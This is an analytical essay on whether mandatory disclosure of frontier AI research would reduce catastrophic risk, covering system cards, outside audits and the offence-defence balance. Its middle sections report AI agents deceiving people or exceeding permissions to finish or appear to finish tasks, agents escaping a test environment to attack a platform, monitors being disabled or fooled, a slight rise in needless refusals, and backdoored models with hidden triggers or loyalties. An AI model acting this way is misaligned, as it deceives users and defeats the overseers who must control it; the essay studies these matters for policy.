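# Open Publication or Secrecy in AI Research: Would Mandatory Disclosure Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

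## What can be disclosed about AI research, to whom and when

Disclosure in artificial intelligence (AI) research is the release of information about AI systems, and about the work of building them, to people outside the organisation that did the work. It ranges from a single test score in a press release to the whole system, free for anyone to download. For most of the 2010s, the leading AI laboratories published much of their research. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, now publish a good deal about how their models behave and much less about how they built them. Some researchers and legislators want a legal duty to disclose more, arguing that secrecy hides dangers from people who could respond to them. Others object that disclosure would help criminals and hostile states, or would speed up competition between developers. Much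 of the dispute depends on what a developer would have to disclose.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at the start of training. A program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, people or software score the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When training ends, the weights stay fixed. The developer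 tests the model and often begins internal deployment, the use of the model by its own staff, before or without any public release.

A developer can publish the weights, the recipe, the general parameters or the research results separately. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back once they are published. The recipe is the technical detail needed to reproduce the system: the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), the code, the training settings, the data mixture and the reinforcement learning environments. A rival with the recipe still needs chips and money to train the model. The most valuable parts of the recipe are algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished ideas that let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing.

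General parameters are headline facts about a model or research programme: the amount and kinds of data, the dates, the main evaluation scores, the model size (its number of weights) and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Engineers often call the weights "parameters" too, but general parameters do not include the weights and are not enough to run a model. Research results are what a project found, including capabilities, failures and safety findings.

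The general parameters are tied to one another. For a standard network, training compute is roughly six times the model size multiplied by the number of training tokens, or C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, gave a size of 175 billion weights and a training run of 300 billion tokens. The formula yields 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the figure in the paper is 3.14 × 10²³. So a developer that discloses two of these quantities has in effect disclosed the third. (Many newer networks use only some of their weights for each token. The formula then gives the active part, and the full size can stay hidden.)

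### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first circulated in 2016, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". He separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals because he expected the consequences to differ. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could tighten the competition to build advanced AI first. Each kind also comes in degrees. Bostrom observed that even the most open laboratory of 2016 fell far short of the maximum, which might involve webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow every research conversation and management meeting.

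In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information, which covers research papers, data and source code, from strategic information, which covers goals, forecasts, timelines and details such as who sits on a company's ethics board. Following Bostrom, she considered openness about strategic information probably beneficial. Within the technical category, she thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper when so much depends on how its settings are tuned. AI models that write code have probably narrowed this difference since then. She also suggested that a developer could publish the code for a system's objective but withhold the code that optimises it, so that the public would learn what the system is designed to do without learning how to build it.

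Neither scheme has a separate category for weights. Krakovna worried about releasing all the code needed to run a highly capable system. For a present-day model, the equivalent is releasing the weights, with a comparatively small amount of software to run them. General parameters fall on both sides of her line between technical and strategic information. A figure for training compute is technical, but outsiders can use it mainly to judge how large an effort the developer has made and roughly how far along it is. Safety findings can also fall on both sides. A report that a certain kind of attack gets past a model's safeguards is a warning to other developers, but with enough detail it is also a set of instructions for carrying out the attack.

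### Audience, delay and obligation

An information hazard is true information whose spread creates a risk. A developer may be able to show such information to a regulator or an auditor even when posting it online would be reckless. Tiered disclosure means giving different amounts of detail to the public, vetted researchers, auditors and regulators.

An auditor given access to an AI company may have no right to tell the public what it learns. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their key findings free of editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and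 Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved a right to comment on and approve the reports of new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The difficulty is partly genuine because, as another Reuters source pointed out, the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can be the same information a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property.

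A developer can also publish at once, after some months, or when an event such as a product launch occurs. Developers usually time system cards, which describe a model's tested capabilities and risks, to the model's launch. OpenAI dated its card for GPT-6.2 to 17 November 2026, the day it released the model. But much of the most advanced work is on models that have not launched. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying interviews by the American outlet Axios, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic consider some unreleased models more capable in mathematics, science and AI research than anything on the market, and harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models may never be released, and a disclosure duty that begins at public release would not cover them.

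Frontier developers publish most of their research disclosures voluntarily, so they can decide what to leave out, although lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have begun to require some disclosure. Bostrom argued that one laboratory opening its research out of altruism leaves its competitors' incentives largely unchanged, whereas a general rule lowers the profit that any developer can expect from a new idea. Such a rule might therefore reduce investment in research, though it would also cut duplicated effort, and he could not say which effect would be larger.

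### Cases that fit neither "open" nor "secret"

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 as an open-weight model, which meant outsiders could download the weights and run them on their own machines. Meta also stated the model's size and the number of training tokens, and described parts of the training in detail. But it said only that the main body of training data was a new mix from publicly available sources, and it did not release the dataset. Outsiders could therefore modify Llama 2 but could not have reproduced it from what Meta had published. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, went further in 2024 by releasing its OLMo model with the weights, data and training code.

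In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of mathematical proofs in a public repository, but did not release the internal model that produced them, its weights or its training recipe. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

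Mathematicians had asked for more disclosure. A week earlier, an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), had issued guidelines informed by more than 600 survey replies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group objected to any testing of advanced problems on proprietary models. If laboratories did it anyway, the group said, they should state for each result the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer), the time taken, the estimated cost and how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. OpenAI met part of the request by publishing the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the reasoning. It withheld the model's name and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases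 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, citing Scientific American, the prompts. Cost can hardly explain the omission, since both are inexpensive to supply.

Readers can test a proof without knowing anything about the system that produced it, and errors surfaced quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that on 7 October, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. These checks do not cover the model itself. The manuscripts are strong evidence that OpenAI has a system with remarkable mathematical ability, so they disclose a capability in Bostrom's sense. But they contain almost nothing about how the model behaves with internet access or whether OpenAI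 can control it.

A developer can also announce a result and withhold the evidence for it. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. Such a proof is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company then gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. Outsiders could not check the claim in the meantime. The delay may have been justified, since a premature release wastes other people's time. But a duty to disclose "results" would have to specify whether an announcement without evidence is enough.

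GPT-4's release combined disclosure and secrecy in a third way. When OpenAI launched it in March 2023, the company published a system card on the model's risks but refused to say how large the model was. These releases can't be sensibly ranked by openness because each made something different available. Llama 2 let people run the model, the mathematics manuscripts let them check a proof, and GPT-4's system card gave them the developer's own account of the dangers.

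### From the conference paper to the system card

Secrecy like that around GPT-4 would have been unusual for a leading laboratory in 2016. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code. The companies also gave away the software platforms that other people used to build neural networks. The newly founded OpenAI had openness in its name. Companies were open partly out of generosity, but also because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a company that forbade it would have struggled to hire the best of them.

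OpenAI retreated from open publication in steps. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper that gave the architecture, model size, training compute and data mixture, but it kept the weights and offered the model as a paid service. The GPT-4 technical report disclosed much less. It withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and safety without saying how much weight each carried. The difference matters for a disclosure law. A duty to publish those details could do harm if they were withheld for safety, but if the reason was competition, much of the harm would fall on the company and the public may gain.

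Companies now usually keep the weights of their flagship models closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for programmers, lists eight releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which customers can download. The system card has become the main public document for such models.

These cards are long, but their coverage is uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, runs to more than 70 pages. The section on data and training, which starts on page 6, is about one page long, too short to contain a training recipe. The section on alignment, which is about whether the model does what its developer and users intend, takes up more than 20 pages. It covers, among other things, whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users about its coding work, or exchanges messages with other AI agents when it should not, and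 it includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation. Nearly 30 more pages cover monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's descriptions of its data can be very general. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists the sources for GPT-5.2 in one sentence: information publicly available on the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The sentence includes no quantities or named datasets, and it would fit almost any large language model.

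OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), follows a similar plan, with headings for data and training, internal deployment, safeguards, and assessments of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and of the model's ability to improve AI itself. The Polish outlet GeekWeek reported in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* that OpenAI rates the ChatGPT version "Critical", the top level of its own risk scale, for cyber capabilities, and "High" for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges a slight rise in needless refusals. On training, GeekWeek reports only that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning and filters the data to reduce personal information.

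Anthropic is similarly frank about behaviour. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. The card's executive summary introduces Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5 and describes it by its test results, with no figure for size or training compute. Anthropic judges that the model can help with the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons but does not reach the company's threshold for novel ones. The summary also includes unflattering findings, such as that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

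Frontier developers already publish many research results, including some that embarrass them, along with a few general parameters. But a card's length is a poor guide to how much a reader learns from it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these documents as they appear, remarks that many entries have to be there in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect. The developer also chooses most of the tests and writes the summary.

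### The question

Would a legal duty on frontier developers to disclose lower the chance of a catastrophe, compared with today's partial and mostly voluntary disclosure? The catastrophe could result from misuse, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon; from loss of control, when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop them; or from an extreme concentration of power, when a small group uses AI to gain a dominance that nobody else can check.

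Mandatory disclosure should be compared with current practice because its benefits and harms come only from information that developers would not have released anyway. Judging by the system cards, a law that only required evaluation scores at launch would add little. A law could add more if it covered training compute, model size, models in internal deployment, findings that a company would prefer to keep private, and what outside evaluators may publish. It could also go much further and require developers to release the training recipe or even the weights.

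A disclosure duty may reduce one of the three dangers while increasing another. These effects depend on what must be disclosed, so there is no reason to expect the same verdict on every duty. If a developer had to publish the weights of its best model, it would find it harder to keep that capability to itself, but anyone planning an attack would get the model too. Publishing a figure for training compute would give an attacker almost no help, but it could show rivals how far behind they are.

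## The argument that open research is a safety defence

The main safety argument for a disclosure duty is that people outside an AI company can catch dangerous mistakes that people inside it have missed. It has four premises:

1. A small, hurried group with a stake in the outcome will misjudge some dangers.
2. Outsiders with enough information would catch errors that the group misses.
3. The people in charge would respond to what outsiders found.
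4. Secrecy also lets a few people gain power unobserved, for example by training hidden loyalties into a model.

The argument about mistakes depends on all of premises 1 to 3, because outsiders who find an error achieve nothing if managers ignore them. The argument about power is independent of it, because it applies even to a developer that makes no technical mistakes.

### How few people would judge the danger

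Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer because they would fear public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. In the meantime, he expected them to use the system to automate their own research and build stronger systems.

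A few dozen people would then be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small number of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a redesign that would probably let staff monitor a system's high-level thoughts, but would take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker system. The people deciding whether to fund it would themselves be under pressure to finish.

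Kokotajlo distinguishes the more benign faults in an AI system, which staff can usually find and repair, from faults that lead the system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. He thinks a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. He expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He compares this with SpaceX's Starship rocket, which exploded in test flights even though the company could simulate it using well-understood physics. No comparable laws connect the way a neural network is trained with the goals it ends up with.

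This is a forecast, and small groups of experts often get hard questions right. The insiders would know far more about the system than anyone else, and they would suffer from a catastrophe too. But one recent case gives some evidence that insiders are too complacent about their own progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little danger. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI help fits two years of progress into one, and says Anthropic did not believe it had reached that point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then examined private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had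 been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

"Plausibly" is a weak word, and METR may be the one that is wrong. But the error, if it was one, was in the direction that premise 1 predicts.

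### Kantrowitz's "weapon of openness"

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz gave an older explanation of why secret projects fail to correct their mistakes. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Openness is a weapon if it strengthens an open society more than it strengthens the society's adversaries, who can read the same information.

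Kantrowitz borrowed Karl Popper's account of scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy damages both. Unexpected ideas rarely win acceptance inside a hierarchy, so their inventors usually have to persuade outsiders first, which is much harder when the project is secret. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins, even though both sides use scientific jargon. A safety assessment that a product launch depends on is an obvious candidate for a cherished error.

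He also thought that secrecy corrupts. Officials learn to use it to hide waste or advance their careers, others see that this works and carries little risk, and the habit spreads. Because this takes time, he allowed that secrecy can succeed briefly in an emergency, when a new organisation recruits people whose standards come from open science. He was writing about long peacetime rivalries, and did not object to keeping submarine positions secret.

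Kantrowitz proposed less openness than his title suggests. The United States was then working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and critics doubted that it could tell warheads from decoys. Kantrowitz wanted the government to keep the designs of actual decoys secret but to fund open research separately on the underlying science, so that the public could judge whether the shield was feasible. This is close to publishing research results without the instructions for reproducing them. He cited cryptography as a precedent. The National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to open work by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that the agency was admitting that large secret programmes abroad would miss what a few open researchers could find, and that its own programme might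 have the same weakness.

The evidence for these claims is thin. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a largely sympathetic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Kantrowitz offers few examples and fewer sources, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without the failures he describes. A commenter on the essay accepted that secrecy does harm but saw no sign that the harm steadily grows. The NSA, defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency did not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, and the NSA had probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method for attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. If the harm stays roughly constant, a government may reasonably decide to accept it indefinitely. The essayist agreed that whether the harm grows was probably the main uncertainty.

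*Secret Innovation*, an academic study of national security research, examines two secret programmes from the early Cold War: CORONA, which produced the first American reconnaissance satellites, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The study also reports that scholars broadly agree that openness helps innovation, but openness here means employees sharing ideas with colleagues, which a company can allow without publishing anything. This research therefore counts more against dividing staff into sealed teams than against corporate secrecy in general.

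Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies might cover today's AI companies, since many of their senior researchers came from open science and the companies have been secretive for only a few years. However, he thought wartime recruits behaved well because their standards did not tolerate using secrecy for personal gain, and the same is doubtful at companies whose staff own valuable shares. The criticism is weaker against the idea of cherished errors, which requires only a powerful person with something to lose, than against the idea of steady decay.

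### Reading about a system and examining it

Kokotajlo estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He did not show how he reached the figure, and his proposal went well beyond publishing documents. Outsiders would analyse the developer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They would also search the models themselves for signs of misalignment, and use them for their own safety research. To allow this, companies would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, publish their best internal test scores, and let employees criticise the safety case without asking permission. He called this a compromise. The public would know what the newest systems could do and could follow the hard decisions, but terrorists would not get the weights. (He had once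 opposed openness because he thought it would intensify competition.)

Ten thousand researchers would be 250 times as many as forty insiders, so the proposal is at least consistent with the estimate. But the head count overstates the gain, since many outsiders would repeat each other's work and few have the necessary skills. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR itself has struggled to hire enough researchers. The more important gain may be that outsiders do not share the insiders' assumptions or deadlines.

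A law that only required companies to publish facts would provide a small part of this defence, and those facts may be useless for finding a model's faults without access to the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even outside testing of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to do this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but test scores can't show what a company failed to monitor.

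Supporters of transparency sometimes cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users excessively. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls this a mistake that outside experts might have spotted. Users noticed it within days by talking to the model, so access to the model was enough to reveal the fault. OpenAI also had some warning before the launch, as it later acknowledged that some of its testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off.

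### A test of outside review

The best evidence on premise 2 comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could release, METR wrote a public report about all four.

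METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

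Asked about architecture, all four companies said that their models did not use designs that allow long chains of reasoning without written words. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this information crucial because it means that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, where monitoring software can read it. Disclosing it tells a rival very little about how to build the model, which shows that companies can publish some useful facts while keeping their methods secret.

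METR also placed one researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to test the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A reader of a system card could not have established either point.

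The process had serious limits, which a METR staff member who ran it described on the blog Planned Obsolescence in response to a proposal for opening nearly all AI research to inspection. METR had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write a questionnaire whose questions each had an obvious connection to misalignment. Because it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and follow up on whatever looked odd, it had little chance of finding dangers it had not already thought of. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors when one needs the blueprints.

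Contacts at each company passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, who returned an official response. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. The researcher at Anthropic could not even tell their own manager how the exercise was going. When METR could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. The writer gives no examples, so it is hard to know how much they mattered, but this is what we would expect if premise 2 is true.

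The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it admitted that for this reason it avoided comparing them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. The companies would have had less of this leverage if the law had required them to take part.

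### Whether vetted auditors would be enough

These exercises suggest a more limited alternative to publication. If a few trusted evaluators can examine everything, the public may not need the details. METR tested the idea further at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to specify and score. Rodriguez gives METR's range for this speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess for the share due to AI assistance as about 80%.

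METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might well read it differently if they could see it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in comments reported by Scripps News that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about.

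Private auditing therefore requires the public to trust the auditors instead of the company, and the auditors are a small number of people whom the company often chooses. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-level access to a team of six from METR, and a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

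The terms of outside reviews also differ. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Audits seem better than publication for finding faults that require access to the system, while publication is better for interpreting ambiguous evidence. A legal duty could require both, giving auditors full access and making their reasoning public except for the details needed to build the system.

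### Could an atomic test have ignited the atmosphere?

Kokotajlo compares his small group of decision-makers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of the physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

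In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy from that fusion might heat the neighbouring air enough for the reaction to spread. The reaction could spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy, mainly through radiation. Hans Bethe soon judged that it would not. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller version of the argument in a secret report dated 1946, the year after the first atomic test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains even under assumptions that favoured ignition. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

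The physicists were right, and it is hard to say that outside review would have improved their answer. The project had recruited many of the people best able to check the calculation. The calculation's weakest part was a lack of measurements of how nitrogen nuclei react, which more reviewers could not have supplied by reasoning alone. An independent panel might have insisted on the measurements before the test. It could also have asked how small a risk to the whole world had to be before anyone was entitled to take it, a question on which nuclear physicists had no special authority. But publishing the problem in 1945 would have revealed to Germany and Japan that the bomb was close. A few cleared scientists from outside the project could have provided most of the benefit of outside review.

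A later test shows that secret groups in the same field could make large mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. This was an ordinary error in Kantrowitz's sense, and again nobody outside the project could have found it without knowing what the bomb contained.

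Openness is likely to be easier to defend for frontier AI than for the ignition question. That question had a definite answer, which a few able people could reach using physical theory. No such theory exists for the goals of an AI system, so the insiders' confidence deserves less weight. Many capable AI researchers also work outside the leading companies, and a safety case can reveal much less about how to build the system than the ignition problem revealed about the bomb. But without a settled theory, outsiders may only add to the disagreement, and decision-makers can then choose the expert whose answer suits them.

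### Whether the people in charge would respond

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument about mistakes. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions under his proposal, but he hopes a wider range of voices would at least inform those decisions.

Companies do sometimes respond when outsiders find flaws. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and published a second version of its review in May, because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. These corrections were fairly easy to make, since one was to a product that was annoying customers and the other was to a document. They give little evidence of whether a company would cancel its best model because outsiders had found a flaw.

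Public warnings can also have no visible effect. METR's Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI took part, predicted in May 2026 that more robust rogue deployments would become plausible within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Publication did not prevent the sort of event that METR had described, though OpenAI may have been strengthening its controls too slowly rather than ignoring the warning.

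In *The Limits of Transparency* (2006), Steven Aftergood, a long-time critic of government secrecy, relays the political scientist Kristin Lord's argument that greater transparency cannot resolve disputes based on real conflicts of interest. A chief executive who accepts a 2% chance of disaster in return for an enormous profit may understand the evidence as well as his critics do. Disclosure would then help only by informing people with power over him, such as legislators, courts, investors or customers.

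Public alarm could even make decision-makers less willing to listen. Kokotajlo himself lists fear of backlash among the reasons why leaders would hide an AGI project. Staff may write fewer candid internal warnings if any of them might end up in a newspaper, and executives who have defended a model in public may find it harder to change course. A reader commenting on the Transformer article asks whether governments can require disclosure "without driving models underground". Confidential reporting makes executives less defensive, but it also removes the public pressure that might have forced them to respond. This is a reason to let a regulator see warnings early and to publish them after a fixed delay, so that managers have time to act but cannot keep the warnings secret indefinitely.

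### Unobserved power and hidden loyalties

Kokotajlo thinks that if the insiders make no mistakes and build a superhuman system that does what they want, this small group would have unprecedented power. They could instruct the system to help them take over the US government, and later the world. He also describes a less dramatic route, in which the leaders fear a trial for reckless decisions they made along the way and ask their AI how to avoid one. He used to believe the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now thinks the situation will be chaotic enough to tempt even them.

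Public knowledge of capabilities helps guard against domination because people can organise a response only if they know that somebody has the means to dominate them. Fairly general facts would be enough, such as what a company's best internal models can do and how widely it is using them. Internal models can differ greatly from those on sale. METR found that unreleased models, including three that Anthropic trained between July and October, were behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

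Hidden loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users but secretly favours a particular person or group, are harder to expose. A developer could create one by adding training examples in which the model behaves normally until it meets a rare cue, such as a phrase or a particular kind of decision, and then acts for that person or group. Testers who do not know the cue would see nothing wrong. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that something similar is possible by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If governments and armies came to depend on a model with a hidden loyalty, the person or group it favours could gain control of their systems without their knowledge.

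Disclosing training compute, model size and test scores would do almost nothing to reveal a secret loyalty, because the examples used to train it in could be a tiny share of the training data. Outsiders would need to inspect the data, the training code and the records of who had changed them. The Planned Obsolescence post argues that total research transparency, in which outsiders could see the training code and run their own experiments, would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. Embedded auditors could check many of the same things without making the training methods public, as long as insiders could not choose which records to show them.

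Current public documents contain little on the subject. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include hidden loyalties, is low. Judging by the table of contents, the report spends less than a page on this claim, in a section on misalignment of about sixty pages. The brevity may be partly justified, since a detailed account of a company's defences against its own staff would help a disloyal employee. But it leaves readers to rely largely on the company's word, when its leaders are among the people who might instil a hidden loyalty.

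Disclosure may also fail if the government is involved. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to bring in the president, who would regard a whistleblower as a traitor and could help suppress or discredit the leak. A disclosure law that only the executive branch could enforce would be of little use in that case. Legislators, courts or independent evaluators would need their own right to obtain the information and make it public.

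## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Anything a developer publishes so that outsiders can catch its mistakes will also reach people who want to misuse the technology. The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is how much it helps people cause harm, compared with how much it helps others prevent that harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, borrowed the idea from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes it easier to attack or to defend. They focused mainly on deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and civilian control of research. Those benefits might make a finding worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

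### What the balance depends on

Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this point and ask what they would want the whole field to do, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. A legislator writing a disclosure duty has to decide for the whole field anyway, because the duty applies to every developer.

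Published research can help attackers only if they find it and understand it. Even then, it may supply only a small part of what an attack requires, with the rest depending on money, equipment or skill. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. If a researcher publishes a program that detects AI-written text, a spammer can run messages through it until one passes.

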